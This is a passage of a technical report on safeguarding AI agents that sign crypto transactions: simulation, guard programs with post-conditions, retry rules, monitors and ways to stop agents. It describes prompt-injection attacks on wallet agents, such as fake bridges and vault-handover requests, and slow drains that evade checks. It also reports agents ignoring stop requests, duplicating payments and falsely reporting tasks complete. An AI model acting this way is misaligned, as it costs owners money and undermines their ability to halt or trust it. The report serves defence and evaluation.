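Simulation shows a transaction's effects. If a function called "claimRewards" would empty the wallet, the simulated balances reveal it. But all ten wallets with simulation in the *WalletProbe* study could show a result that differed from what happened later, because another transaction could execute first. *WalletProbe* calls this "an inherent limitation". It also found 26 contracts whose behaviour depended on values that a simulator has to guess. Such a contract could look harmless in the preview and take the money on the real blockchain. Two wallets, MetaMask and Rabby,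 were vulnerable to this and stopped showing previews for such transactions.

Scam Sniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* describes a theft that exploited the delay between simulation and signing. A phishing site offered a user a small payment of ETH, and the wallet's simulation correctly showed that payment. The attackers then changed the contract's state. About 30 seconds later, the user signed and lost 143.45 ETH, worth about $460,895. A fresh simulation just before signing, which Scam Sniffer recommends, would probably have exposed the attack. It would not have helped if the state had changed after the user signed, while the transaction was waiting to be included in a block.

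A second model can detect problems that nobody wrote a rule for, such as a payment unrelated to the owner's request. But nobody can specify exactly which transactions it will approve, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that attackers can craft inputs that get past an agent and its reviewer at the same time. The reviewer's approval is also based on the state of the blockchain at the time of the review, so a sensible approval can lead to a loss if that state changes before the transaction executes.

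A post-condition is a requirement that a transaction's result must meet, or the blockchain cancels the transaction. Cancelling reverses every balance change except the sender's fee. Many traders already use a post-condition when they set the minimum amount they will accept from a swap. The check runs inside the transaction, so nobody can change anything between the check and the transaction taking effect.

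In an example from Stacks, a blockchain with built-in post-conditions, a user agrees to give 5 units of the currency on a donation page, but the contract contains code that takes 100. The network compares the transfer with the user's limit and aborts the transaction. Stacks post-conditions track only who sends an asset and how much. A condition could require a trading pool to send out a certain number of tokens, but it could not verify that the intended recipient's wallet held them after the transaction.

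On Ethereum, a smart-contract wallet can run such tests itself. *EIP-7906* (Forshtat, Nacson and colleagues, 2025), still a draft, proposes adding them to the network, so that a test could read every change a transaction has made to balances, stored data and code before the changes become permanent. It also explains that no post-condition can protect Bob's tokens from a contract he once approved to withdraw them, because the contract's owner can do so in a separate transaction that doesn't carry Bob's conditions. A condition can also fail if it looks up its reference values during the transaction, because a harmful transaction could first move the price that the condition relies on and then pass.

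It also matters who sets the conditions, because an agent that has read an attacker's text may set a swap's minimum output at zero.

### How Proof-Gated Signing works

Ghosh's method, Proof-Gated Signing, gives this job to a separate program, the guard, which holds the signing key. The agent can only propose transactions. For each proposal, the guard does the following:

1. It simulates the transaction on a copy of the current blockchain.
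2. It measures the effects on the wallet. These include changes in balances, the amounts that approved payees receive, and any remaining permissions to withdraw tokens. The guard refuses immediately if money would go to an ordinary account that is not on the payee list, if an untrusted contract would keep a permission, if the wallet would lose a contract it owns, or if a token without a known price would move in or out.
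3. It tries to prove that the result obeys the owner's loss policy. A solver searches a range of prices for any combination that would break the policy. If it finds one, the guard refuses and gives the agent those prices as the reason.
4. It derives post-conditions. The wallet may not pay out more than in the simulation, and it must receive at least the simulated amount less a small tolerance. The solver then searches again, this time over every result that meets these conditions. If one of them could break the policy, the guard removes the tolerance and tries once more before refusing.
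5. It signs the transaction and the post-conditions together. The wallet's code records the balances, executes the transaction and compares the balances again. If any condition fails, the wallet cancels everything.

The second proof, in step 4, deals with drift by covering every result that the wallet would accept, so the guard doesn't need to predict which one will occur. Even if traders move the price or administrators replace code, a transaction completes only if it meets its conditions, and the solver has already shown that any result meeting them obeys the policy.

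The policy compares what the wallet loses with what it sends out. For each asset a, let Δₐ be the change in the wallet's balance, πₐ the amount that goes to approved payees, and pₐ the price. Then

L = −Σ Δₐpₐ − Σ πₐpₐ

V = Σ (max(−Δₐ, 0) − πₐ)pₐ

L is the loss, meaning the fall in the wallet's total value that approved payments do not explain. V is the outflow, the value of everything that leaves the wallet apart from those payments. A transaction must satisfy two rules:

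L ≤ sV + f

W_spent + L ≤ W_max

Here s is the fraction of the outflow that the agent may lose to fees and poor prices, and f is a small fixed allowance. W_spent is what the wallet has lost so far this session, and W_max is the session budget.

If Bob's agent pays $8,000 to Alice, an approved payee, L and V are both zero and the guard allows the payment. If the agent sends $8,000 to a contract that returns nothing, L and V are both $8,000. With s at 3% and f at $25, the limit is $265 (3% of $8,000, plus $25), so the guard blocks the payment.

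### A swap under changing prices

Ghosh's experiments used those values of s and f, a tolerance of 1%, a session budget of $5,000, and a price band of ±0.5%, within which the guard assumes the true price of each asset lies. Suppose Bob's agent wants to sell its 10,000 USDC when WETH costs $2,500. At that price it would ideally get 4 WETH, but after fees the simulation shows 3.98. The guard sets the floor 1% lower:

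3.98 × 0.99 = 3.9402 WETH

The worst prices for Bob are the highest for the token he sells and the lowest for the token he buys, which are $1.005 for USDC and $2,487.50 for WETH. If the swap delivers only the floor amount at these prices, then

L = 10,000 × 1.005 − 3.9402 × 2,487.50 ≈ $248.75

V = 10,000 × 1.005 = $10,050

sV + f = 0.03 × 10,050 + 25 = $326.50

The worst-case loss of about $249 is below the limit of about $327, so the guard signs the transaction as long as Bob's wallet has not already lost more than about $4,751 in the session.

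Suppose a trader buys WETH just ahead of Bob's transaction, so the pool would deliver only 3.5 WETH. Bob would lose $1,250 at the original price. Since 3.5 WETH is below the floor, the wallet cancels the swap. Bob keeps his 10,000 USDC and pays only the network fee.

If the pool would deliver 3.95 WETH, the swap goes through. A trader who reads the floor in the pending transaction can therefore try to take the whole tolerance of 0.0398 WETH, or about $100. A smaller tolerance reduces what the trader can take but cancels more legitimate swaps when prices move slightly. A larger one may violate the policy. With a 2% tolerance, the worst-case loss would be about $348, which exceeds the limit, so the guard would fall back to requiring the full 3.98 WETH.

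A person could do this calculation without a solver, because the worst case under this policy is always at the edge of the price range. Ghosh acknowledges this and uses a solver mainly because more complicated policies, such as a minimum holding across several currencies, would be harder to calculate without one.

### What the tests found

Ghosh tested the method on a private blockchain, with a wallet holding about $1.85 million. The 260 scripted scenarios covered 14 types of attack and 12 types of harmless activity, each in ten versions with different amounts. Regardless of the guard's policy, a scenario counted as harmful if, without any defence, value reached an attacker or was destroyed, or if an attacker took over a vault that the wallet owned. The simulation check in the table also applied the loss policy, but without post-conditions.

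| Defence | Harmful cases prevented | Harmless cases passed | Attackers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 140 | 120 of 120 | $12.18 million |
| Allowlist | 100 of 140 (71.4%) | 100 of 120 (83.3%) | $558,000 |
| Simulation and loss policy | 81 of 140 (57.9%) | 117 of 120 (97.5%) | $855,000 |
| Proof-Gated Signing | 131 of 140 (93.6%) | 117 of 120 (97.5%) | $42,000 |

Most of the differences come from drift, which occurred in 50 of the harmful cases when an attacker changed something after the check. Simulation missed all 50 and the allowlist missed 40. Under Proof-Gated Signing, no attacker gained. It cancelled 40 of the transactions, and the other ten went through normally because an attacker who could read the post-conditions found no profitable trade that satisfied them. The outcome in those ten cases depended on the pool's fees and size as well as on the tolerance, so a real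 trader might sometimes find a profit.

In the 90 cases without drift, the allowlist stopped every attack, while Proof-Gated Signing stopped 81. Most of the attacks used contracts that were not on the list, and so did the 20 harmless transactions that the allowlist refused. Since the two methods missed different attacks, using both would have stopped all 140 and let 100 of the 120 harmless transactions through. For an agent that needs only a few contracts, the added protection would be worth the refused transactions.

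The three harmless transactions that Proof-Gated Signing refused were swaps of about $100,000 to $117,000 in a small pool. They would have cost 2.2% to 2.6%, which is within the 3% limit, but the price band adds about one percentage point to the worst case, which pushed them over the limit.

A check took a median of 0.16 seconds and added about 41,000 gas, which is roughly $1 at a gas price of 10 gwei and an ETH price of $2,500. That is cheap for a $10,000 swap but could exceed the value of a small purchase.

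Ghosh also had a second model, Claude Opus 5.5, review 120 of the scenarios, half of which were attacks. In one run, the model received the owner's task and a readable version of the transaction. In another, it also received the simulation's results. It stopped 35 of the 60 attacks in each run, while Proof-Gated Signing stopped 56.

The totals don't reflect how much the results changed for each type of case. With the simulation, the model caught all five attacks that used a fake trading pool, up from one, and it passed 98% of the harmless cases instead of 85%. But it also approved all five attacks in which an administrator replaced a pool's code, up from two. The simulation had run before the replacement and showed nothing wrong, which apparently led the model to approve them. With only five attacks of each type, the sizes of these changes are uncertain. They do show how more evidence can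 make a reviewer worse when the evidence describes a state that no longer exists at execution.

Without the simulation, the second model also objected to all five large swaps that set no minimum amount, before any trader had taken advantage of them. The guard cannot do this. The model refused five harmless swaps for the same reason, which was reasonable caution even though the owner missed those trades.

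### Agents facing planted instructions

In a further experiment, Ghosh had live agents operate the wallet. Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku were each given the same ten tasks, for 20 episodes in total. Six of the ten tasks contained an injected instruction.

Both models ignored a false invoice and a promoted fake pool, and neither paid an invented fee, although Haiku abandoned that task. Opus also declined a fake token giveaway and a request to hand over ownership of the vault. Haiku reported that it had tried to act on both, but a safety filter in its software blocked the calls before they reached the guard. Both models proposed a deposit into a fake bridge, a contract that claims to move assets to another blockchain, and the guard refused it.

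The agents resisted the injection in eight of the 12 affected episodes. They knew they were on a test blockchain, which may have affected how careful they were. The result supports training better models, since most attacks failed before any outside check was needed. It also supports treating the model as an untrusted component, because the better model still failed once. The second model had approved all five scripted versions of the fake bridge, so a review by another copy of Opus might well have approved the deposit.

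The guard blocked the fake bridge because it rejects any unapproved deposit that returns nothing to the wallet, not because it detected fraud. It would also block a genuine bridge, since the assets arrive on another blockchain. An owner who needs a bridge has to authorise it separately, and protection against fakes then depends on whether the list of authorised bridges is correct.

### Losses that stay within the rules

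All nine attacks that succeeded against Proof-Gated Signing were slow drains, in which the agent made a series of swaps in an attacker's pool and lost about 1.8% on each. Bad luck and ordinary fees can cost that much, so no test of a single transaction could distinguish the theft from normal trading. The session budget stopped the swaps after losses of $4,530 to $4,760, compared with $5,700 to $10,800 without a guard. But the budget resets each session, so an attacker who continued for ten sessions could take almost $50,000.

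A smaller budget would limit the theft but also interrupt legitimate transactions, because fees count towards it. Ghosh ran five sessions of 40 harmless transactions, and the budget ran out in three sessions, after 23 to 31 transactions. The guard refused 17 of the 200 transactions, nine of them because of the budget. Four of the 17 were impossible withdrawals, which it correctly refused. In another run, the pools' prices moved away from the fixed prices the guard used, and only 155 of the 200 transactions passed. Ghosh suggests that the budget should grow with trading volume.

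The mathematical guarantee also requires that the guard's code is correct and keeps the key from the agent, the wallet's code enforces the conditions, the token contracts report balances accurately, and true prices lie within the band. A sudden crash could push prices outside the band. The guarantee doesn't cover assets that the guard doesn't track, such as digital collectibles, or messages that authorise a withdrawal without a transaction from the wallet. Other software would have to control the signing of those messages.

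Finally, the policy has to express what the owner wants. A payment to an approved payee doesn't count as a loss, so if a thief's address were on the payee list, the guard would let the agent send it money up to that payee's cap. The guard would also let the agent pay Alice before she had finished the roof. Bob has to rely on the surveyor's report to prevent that, because his wallet balances contain no information about the roof.

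Ghosh designed both the guard and the attacks, so the 93.6% score covers only attacks Ghosh had thought of. The pools were simple, the guard used fixed prices, and the attackers followed scripts. A rerun of all the scripted tests gave identical results, which makes a recording error unlikely, but the rerun included no new kinds of attack.

An audit of the first draft found that the guard credited payments at the amount sent instead of the amount received. With a token that charges a transfer fee, an attacker could raise the fee after the check and take part of the payment, while the wallet's balance changed as expected. Ghosh added a condition on what the payee receives, along with ten scenarios to test it. Without that condition, all ten attacks succeeded, and the attacker took 30% to 90% of each payment. The original tests had not exposed the flaw because none of them included this attack.

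Ghosh proposes testing the guard against new attacks by people who have not seen it, and against a replay of historical thefts. It would also help to measure how often real transactions drift between simulation and execution. The study did not do this, so an owner can't tell whether drift threatens one transaction in a hundred or one in a million.

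## Handling failed, uncertain and repeated transactions

On 30 April 2026, an AI agent tried to make its owner's scheduled daily swap of 200 USDT, a dollar-backed token, for bitcoin. The wallet software reported that the swap had failed, so the agent tried again. Both swaps went through, three minutes apart, and the owner spent 400 USDT instead of 200. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (Yin, 2026) describes the incident, which happened in Yin's own wallet system. The software needed to find out what had happened to the first swap before it allowed a second. A post-condition would not have prevented the second swap, because it tests one transaction at a time and each swap was valid.

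### Execution fidelity

Yin's remedy aims for a property called execution fidelity, which means that either nothing happens or exactly the previewed transaction happens, once. If τ is the previewed transaction and R is the collection of transactions that take effect, then

R = ∅ or R = {τ}

R counts copies, so the duplicated swap, with R = {τ, τ}, violates the property.

The preview must fully specify a single transaction, including the wallet, blockchain, address, asset and amount. "Deposit all my USDC to Hyperliquid" (an exchange) is specific enough if the user holds 54.33 USDC at one address. "Move my stables somewhere safer" doesn't specify a token or a destination, so the agent should ask the user instead of guessing.

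Yin allows for six faults:

- The model chooses the wrong transaction, however far it is from what the owner asked for.
- The blockchain's state changes between planning and sending.
- After sending, nobody can tell for a while whether the transaction took effect, or a server gives a wrong answer.
- The agent calls a tool again, particularly after an error.
- The network delivers the same request twice.
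- The request comes from software acting for the owner, with no person present.

### Seven rules from three kinds of violation

A transaction can violate execution fidelity if nobody previewed it, if it differs from the preview, or if it happens more than once. Yin derives the rules by asking what would prevent each violation.

No money can leave the wallet without a signature, so the software can block unpreviewed transactions by withholding the private key until it has a confirmation. It must also check that whoever confirms has permission. It checks the balance just before signing to prevent altered transactions. If the previewed swap was for 200 USDT and the wallet now holds only 150, the software must refuse the swap rather than reduce it to 150, because nobody previewed a swap of that amount.

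A transaction can be repeated because the wallet software misreports it, the agent decides to retry, or the network delivers a request again. Handling these different causes requires four rules.

| Rule | What the software must do | Violation it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Withhold the key until it has a confirmation of the preview | Unpreviewed |
| Limited permission | Reject callers that lack permission for this type of action | Unpreviewed |
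| Sufficient balance | Read the balance from the blockchain and refuse if it is too low | Altered |
| No false failure | Report "uncertain" if it cannot find the transaction | Repeated |
| No false success | Report "sent" only after finding the transaction on the blockchain | Repeated |
| Safe retry | Allow a retry only after confirming that the first attempt had no effect | Repeated |
| Duplicate requests | Recognise a repeated request and return the earlier response | Repeated |

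The rule against false success fits this scheme less well than the other rules do. An owner who wrongly believes a payment went through is more likely to miss the payment than to make it twice, and a missed payment doesn't violate execution fidelity.

The rule on duplicate requests came from an incident on 1 May 2026. An outside service sent the agent a signal to rebalance a portfolio. The agent started, but a server between them returned an error, so the service sent the same signal again eight seconds later. Yin's software now stores a fingerprint of each request for 30 seconds and returns the original response to any repeat in that time. A repeat that arrives after 31 seconds counts as a new request, so the length of this window affects safety.

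### From preview to "sent" or "uncertain"

In Yin's system, a transaction goes through these steps:

1. The agent calls a wallet tool with the request and with confirmation set to "false". If the software can't turn the request into a single transaction, it asks for clarification.
2. The software checks the caller's permission and reads the balance directly from the blockchain, since a cached figure may be out of date.
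3. It returns a preview that includes the addresses, amount, fees and expected output.
4. Once the owner has confirmed, the agent calls the tool again with confirmation set to "true". In unattended operation, the permission check takes the place of the owner's confirmation.
5. The software repeats its checks, obtains the key, signs the transaction and sends it.
6. It looks for the transaction for up to 12 seconds. If it finds it, it reports "sent". Otherwise it reports "uncertain" and gives a link where the owner can look it up.

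The published pseudocode recomputes the transaction in the second call but does not compare the result with the preview. An implementation needs that comparison because a model or a price service could return a different result the second time.

A twelve-second timeout lasts one Ethereum slot, and a valid transaction can easily take longer to get into a block. When the time runs out, the transaction may have gone through, may still be waiting, or may have disappeared. "Failed" would be correct only in the last case, and the software can't determine which case applies. The label matters because an agent has good reason to retry a transaction reported as "failed", but reason to investigate one reported as "uncertain".

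The label alone isn't enough. Before the duplicated swap, Yin had corrected the wallet software after a near miss, but the agent that scheduled purchases still treated the wallet's first response as final. Yin added the safe-retry rule to the scheduling agent that week.

Software can wrongly report success when a server accepts a transaction and returns its hash (the fingerprint that identifies it) but the transaction never reaches the network. Software that finds a transaction in a block also has to check whether it succeeded, since Ethereum includes failed transactions in blocks and charges fees for them.

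Sellers can make a similar mistake. In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a program called Tamarin to search models of four payment protocols for sequences of events that break a stated security property. In the version of x402 for the Cardano blockchain, a seller could deliver the goods while the payment was still pending, and would go unpaid if the payment never went through. The specification recommended waiting for confirmation but didn't require it.

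The confirmation rule once failed because of a programming error. Some client software sent the confirmation setting as the text "false" instead of a true-or-false value. In Python, any non-empty text counts as true, so the wallet tool treated "false" as approval and went ahead without a confirmed preview. Yin's tools now interpret the text explicitly. A safer design would accept only an exact "true" and treat everything else, including a missing value, as a refusal.

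### What the theorem proves

Yin proves that a session obeying all seven rules satisfies execution fidelity, no matter which of the six faults occur. An unintended transaction can then happen only if the model chooses the wrong transaction at the start.

The proof assumes that the wallet's code is correct and can't be bypassed, that the keys are safe, that the blockchain doesn't reorganise, and that the server reports the chain's state correctly. The "false" error broke the first assumption. On Ethereum, the assumption about reorganisation is safe only after finality. The theorem covers only one session at a time, so it doesn't apply when a repeated request arrives after the 30-second window and opens a new session. A balance check can't guarantee how much a swap will return, which requires a post-condition.

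When the owner is present, the theorem leaves them only one short preview to compare with what they meant. Yin expects this to take a fraction of a second.

In unattended operation, nobody makes this comparison. The software checks whether the agent has the authority to make transfers, but not whether this transfer is the right one. Suppose the owner tells the agent to send one unit of a token, and the agent misreads it as ten. The preview shows ten, the agent has permission, and the wallet sends ten units once. This satisfies execution fidelity, although the recipient has nine units too many and the owner may never get them back. Lobstar Wilde's gift of its entire token balance could also have satisfied execution fidelity, because the agent meant to send that number of tokens.

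The theorem therefore protects an unattended agent against software and network faults but not against bad judgement. Limiting the agent's permissions helps only a little with prompt injection. If an agent may make transfers but not swaps, an attacker can still get it to transfer tokens. Yin thinks the most valuable improvement would be permissions that also cover the content of a transaction, such as the spending caps and lists of allowed recipients in Bob's rewritten mandate.

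### When a plan stops halfway

The theorem applies to individual transactions, but many tasks need several. Suppose Bob's agent has to swap his ETH for USDC and then pay Alice. It swaps all of his ETH, which leaves none for the network fee on the payment, so the payment fails. The swap and the preview were correct, but Alice hasn't been paid and Bob now holds USDC instead of ETH.

Yin guarantees only that the completed steps are the first steps of the plan, in order and without repeats. The software still needs a rule for what to do next. If it restarts the whole plan, it may swap more of Bob's money. It could instead finish the payment once Bob has added some ETH, or swap the USDC back, which would incur fees and might get a worse price. Jiang and colleagues say a payment protocol needs a defined outcome for partial failure, such as a refund or a retry.

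On a single blockchain, the agent can often avoid the problem by putting both steps into one transaction, so that both happen or neither does. In wallets that follow the EIP-5792 standard, an application can request this with the "atomicRequired" setting. Startale's *batched calls* warns that without this setting, the wallet may run the steps as separate transactions. A single transaction can't cover a transfer between two blockchains, because neither blockchain can cancel what has happened on the other.

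The software also has to read the status of a batch correctly. In Base's documentation, code 200 means that the batch completed, 500 that the blockchain fully reversed the batch and 600 that it was partly reversed. A program that treats every code other than 200 as "nothing happened" would repeat steps that had already succeeded. The meanings also vary. In Base's list, code 400 means that the batch failed before it reached the blockchain, but in Startale's it means a reversal.

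A service that promises to carry out several steps together can still complete only some of them. Yin's system used an exchange that offered to cancel and replace an order in one action. The exchange cancelled the original order but then rejected the replacement, which left the user with no order. Yin's software now checks the new order's requirements itself before requesting the change.

### The 60-prompt test

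Yin tested the system with 60 prompts, each designed to provoke a known kind of failure, and compared it with the same models and wallet tools without the rules. The table gives the share of prompts that each model handled safely.

| Model | With the rules | Without the rules | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 81.7% | 10.2% | 71.5 points |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 86.7% | 10.0% | 76.7 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60.0% | 56.7% | 3.3 points |

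A fourth model, GPT-5 nano, scored 31.7% without the rules. With them, it was so slow that Yin collected results for only 19 to 22 prompts per condition, too few for a useful comparison.

The rules made a large difference for Claude and MiniMax because, without them, both usually tried to move money straight away. Gemini did not do so on 46 of the 60 prompts, so the rules had little left to prevent, and its gain was 3.3 points, or two prompts. Yin concludes that a developer who tests a safety system with only one model could report almost any benefit.

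Gemini's caution doesn't make the rules unnecessary, because the test without them covered only one turn. It recorded whether the model's first response included a call to a tool that moves money. It never ran the tool, returned an error or gave the model a chance to reconsider. Claude's score of 10.2% therefore measures what it would attempt first, not how often it would lose money. This part of the test also couldn't show whether any model would retry after a false report of failure, which is how the owner lost control of the 200 USDT swap.

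The scoring also favoured caution. A language model classified each response, and a fixed rule then counted any refusal, preview or request for clarification as a pass unless the prompt called for a completed transaction. This is reasonable for a vague request such as "Move my stables somewhere safer", but a wallet that refused nearly everything could also score well. Yin didn't measure how often the rules blocked ordinary requests. The classifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was also one of the models tested.

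The individual rules are harder to judge. Switching off either the balance check or the rule against false success changed the scores by less than four points, partly because agents could look up balances in other ways. Yin tested the other five rules in separate programs that imitated the wallet's code. For each rule, the program handled all 20 test cases with the rule on and between zero and eight with it off. These results show that the code works as intended, but Yin wrote both the rules and the tests.

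Outsiders can't check the results because Yin has not released the prompts or the scores. Yin cites the privacy of real wallets, though the experiment used newly created ones, and acknowledges that the experiment's data could be published separately.

### Outcomes of 87 scheduled purchases

The system has also handled 108 real-money transactions on eight blockchains and trading platforms since 7 April 2026. Yin withholds the transaction hashes, which would reveal the owner's finances, and presents the record as evidence that the system is in use, not as proof that the rules work.

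The record includes 87 runs of the scheduled purchase. The agent completed the purchase in 28 runs (32%) and referred the decision to a person in another 28. The wallet software reported an error in 21 (24%), and a safety rule stopped the remaining 10 (11%).

Fewer than a third of the runs therefore worked without help. That may be acceptable for a small daily purchase, since missing a day usually does little harm. It would be a serious problem for an agent that had to repay a loan before liquidation, especially if nobody was available to answer its questions.

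Yin treats the share of blocked runs as a minimum estimate of how often the rules interfere unnecessarily, because no attacker was involved. But stopping may have been correct in some of these runs, for instance if the wallet held too little USDT. The published figures don't show how many of the 59 incomplete runs stopped unnecessarily.

Yin reports no duplicate transactions among the 87 runs and says the duplicated swap happened before the safe-retry rule was in place. However, the figures supposedly cover the agents' entire history, which should include that swap, so it is unclear which runs Yin counted. Even if none of the 87 runs produced a duplicate, the underlying duplicate rate could still be as high as about 3%.

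### Why a missing transaction may still arrive

The safe-retry rule requires the agent to confirm that the first attempt had no effect, but a pending transaction may still take effect after the agent checks.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, used simulated services such as billing and email to measure how often agents repeat an action when they are unsure whether it succeeded. When the action had taken effect and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of runs, because they checked first. When the request was still in progress, they repeated it in 56% of runs, because they checked, found nothing and sent it again before the original arrived. Waiting a minute didn't help, since the original took 90 seconds. In 90% of all runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

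These rates come from an artificial mix of services and delays, so they don't predict how often a payment agent would pay twice. But Li also proves that checking alone can't solve the problem. Suppose an agent always completes its task within ten minutes when its first request is lost. To do that, it must send a second request within those ten minutes. If the first request is instead delayed by an hour, the agent sees the same evidence during those ten minutes, so it still sends the second request and both take effect. Preventing this requires either a known limit on the delay or a way to make repeated requests harmless.

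Many online services prevent duplicate actions with an idempotency key, a label that stays the same across retries. The service acts only once for each label. When Li added these keys to every service that needed them, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a delayed request caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that omitted or changed the key.

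Ordinary code should choose the key instead of the model, because code can attach the right one every time, however the prompt is worded. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna the correct key and a wrong one. Luna used the correct key in 39 of 40 cases when the prompt called the wrong one an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was called a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models always chose correctly.

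An agent can also pass a test despite making a duplicate payment. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) describes a task in which Claude Sonnet 5 had to send $200 to each of eight coworkers. In one run, it paid a coworker twice after an ambiguous error. The duplicate payment emptied the account, so the agent had to charge the last payment to the user's card. The run still passed because the test checked only that each coworker had received payments of $200.

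Blockchains have their own protection against repeated transactions. An Ethereum account can use each serial number, called a nonce, only once. Safe's *Why are transactions with the same nonce conflicting with each other?* explains that only one of two transactions with the same nonce can succeed. If the second USDT swap had reused the first one's nonce, only one of them could have gone through. But an agent that asks its wallet for a new transaction will usually get the next nonce and lose this protection.

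Each Solana transaction refers to a recent block and expires after 150 more blocks, or about 1 minute 19 seconds. Solana's *Retrying Transactions* warns developers not to sign a replacement before the original expires, because the network could accept both.

### What to do with an ambiguous result

Ordinary code should carry out the following procedure, so that it doesn't depend on the model's reading of an error message:

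1. **Save the details before sending.** The software stores the signed transaction, its hash, its purpose, and its serial number or expiry. Without these, an agent that crashes can't look for its own payment.
2. **Query the blockchain.** If the transaction succeeded, the software marks the payment as done. If it is in a final block but failed, only the fee is gone and a new attempt is safe. If it is pending or missing, the software can resend the identical signed transaction, which cannot execute twice.
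3. **Confirm absence.** On Solana, the transaction must have expired without appearing in the final record. On Ethereum, another transaction with the same serial number must have become final. MetaMask's *Why can't I replace a pending transaction?* confirms that users can replace a pending transaction this way, so the software can use up the number by sending an empty payment to the owner's own address.
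4. **Retry with a new preview.** Prices and balances may have changed, so the software repeats every check. In a plan with several steps, it retries only those that remain.
5. **Escalate if absence remains unconfirmed.** The software reports "uncertain", gives the owner the hash and blocks any new payment for the same purpose until the owner decides.

How long to wait before escalating depends on how much harm a delay would do. A daily bitcoin purchase can wait until the next day. If Bob's loan on Ethereum is close to liquidation, his agent can skip step 3 and immediately send a new repayment with the same serial number and a higher fee. Bob repays only once, whichever version gets into a block first.

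## Monitoring agents, stopping them and recovering funds

An owner who doesn't approve transactions will discover most mistakes only after they happen. The final loss depends on how soon someone notices, what they can switch off, and whether anyone can get the money back.

### What to watch

A monitor is ordinary software that compares an agent's transactions with its usual behaviour. A monitor that reads transactions from the blockchain can't prevent the first bad one, but it may prevent later ones. Allen and colleagues suggest adding a circuit breaker, which automatically suspends an agent's permissions when the agent spends unusually fast or departs from its declared behaviour. They compare it to stock exchanges' trading halts.

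The loss rate is the most direct signal, but the monitor has to measure it over more than one period. The slow drains in Ghosh's tests stayed within a budget that reset every session, but a 30-day total would have exposed them. The monitor should also value tokens at what a quick sale would bring rather than at the quoted price.

An unusual recipient is most useful as a warning signal when an agent normally pays the same few people. For an agent like Lobstar Wilde, which gave money to strangers, an unusual amount is a better signal. The monitor should treat a new permission to withdraw tokens like a payment to a new recipient.

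A repeated action, such as two swaps of 200 USDT three minutes apart, may be a faulty retry. The monitor needs the agent's schedule to distinguish a faulty retry from a planned repeat, such as a daily purchase.

An owner with one agent can't easily see that many agents are acting alike, but the platform that runs them can, and so can anyone who analyses the market's public record.

Most alarms will be false if errors are rare. Suppose an agent makes 200 payments a month, one payment in 1,000 is wrong, and the monitor catches every error but also flags 1% of correct payments. The monitor will raise about two false alarms a month and one real alarm every five months, so only one alarm in eleven will be real. Pausing on every alarm is still sensible for ordinary payments, because the recipient can usually wait an hour for the money. The monitor needs only permission to pause payments, so a thief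 who takes it over can interrupt the agent but can't spend anything.

### Five ways to stop an agent

| Tool | Who can use it | How fast it works | What it leaves unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing the agent | The owner or the company that runs it | Immediately, for new decisions | Transactions already sent, open loans and trades, and any thief who has the key |
| Revoking its key | The owner of the wallet | Once the cancellation is in a block, often within seconds | Withdrawal permissions the agent has granted, and any other keys |
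| Pausing the contract | Its administrators, if the code includes a pause | As soon as enough of them sign | Every user's unfinished business, and money that has already left |
| Withdrawal delay | The owner or a chosen guardian, who can cancel during the wait | Before the money leaves, if someone is watching | Losses from trading inside the account |
| Automatic halt at a loss limit | Software, at a limit the owner or platform has set | Soon after the loss reaches the limit | The loss so far, and holdings that may keep falling |

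A pause has to stop the software that runs the agent, because the model can ignore a message asking it to stop, as Summer Yue's email agent did three times. In the DX Terminal Pro trading contest, the pause worked outside the model. Pausing left owners holding their tokens, but they could also order an emergency liquidation, which sold the tokens at whatever price the market offered.

Revoking keys protects a wallet only if the owner knows about every key that controls it. *Automated Reward Wallet Attack Postmortem* (minerxbt, 2026) describes a theft on 7 May 2026 from wallets that automatically paid out rewards for the Moats App project. The project was moving to wallets that require several signatures, but an old key with broad permissions still controlled the reward wallets. The thief moved the money from the Avalanche blockchain to Solana.

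Permissions to withdraw tokens also remain in force after an owner revokes the key that granted them, because the permissions belong to the wallet. The security firm BlockSec advises operators of trading bots to check for leftover permissions after each trade and remove them. An owner who has just stopped a faulty agent should do the same.

Pausing a contract affects everyone who uses it. If a lending platform's pause blocks repayments but not liquidations, borrowers can lose collateral they would have saved by repaying. If it blocks both, lenders bear the risk that the collateral falls in price. Those who hold the power to pause can also abuse it, or a thief can steal it from them.

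Stopping everything an agent does may be the wrong response when it manages an open loan. Suppose Bob owes $6,000 against collateral worth $10,000, and the platform liquidates loans when the debt exceeds 80% of the collateral's value. If he stops his agent on Friday and the collateral loses 30% over the weekend, it will be worth $7,000, which supports a debt of only $5,600. A $400 repayment would have been just enough to prevent liquidation, but the stopped agent could not make it.

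Bob can avoid this by issuing a second key that can only be used to repay this loan from a small reserve, and leaving it active when he revokes the main one. If the software using the second key malfunctions, it can at most repay some of his debt too early and waste a little on fees.

### When many agents do the same thing

On the third day of DX Terminal Pro, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought the token FEET within one hour. The agents could not message each other, but they read the same market data. Barton and colleagues explain that each purchase increased the trading volume and price momentum that the next agents saw.

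Selling could spread in the same way. In the largest sell-off, of a token called POOPCOIN, there were 438 sales, with a median gap of 9.5 seconds between them. At that pace, about 30 more sales would take place before an owner who took five minutes to respond to an alert did anything.

Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 sell cascades over the 21 days, defining a cascade as at least ten vaults selling the same token within ten minutes. That threshold is low for a contest with roughly 300,000 transactions, an average of almost 100 every ten minutes. If these were split evenly among 12 tokens and between buying and selling, each token would have about four sales every ten minutes, so many of the cascades may have been little more than busy periods.

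Barton and colleagues could not isolate the cause of the cascades. People also rush into and out of memecoins, and the contest had no comparison group with different models. The researchers think the shared model, prompt structure and market data probably amplified the cascades. They also report that 92.9% of trades occurred in five-minute periods when agents were both buying and selling the same token. This shows that the agents did not all act alike, but a period would count even if it had only one purchase among hundreds of sales.

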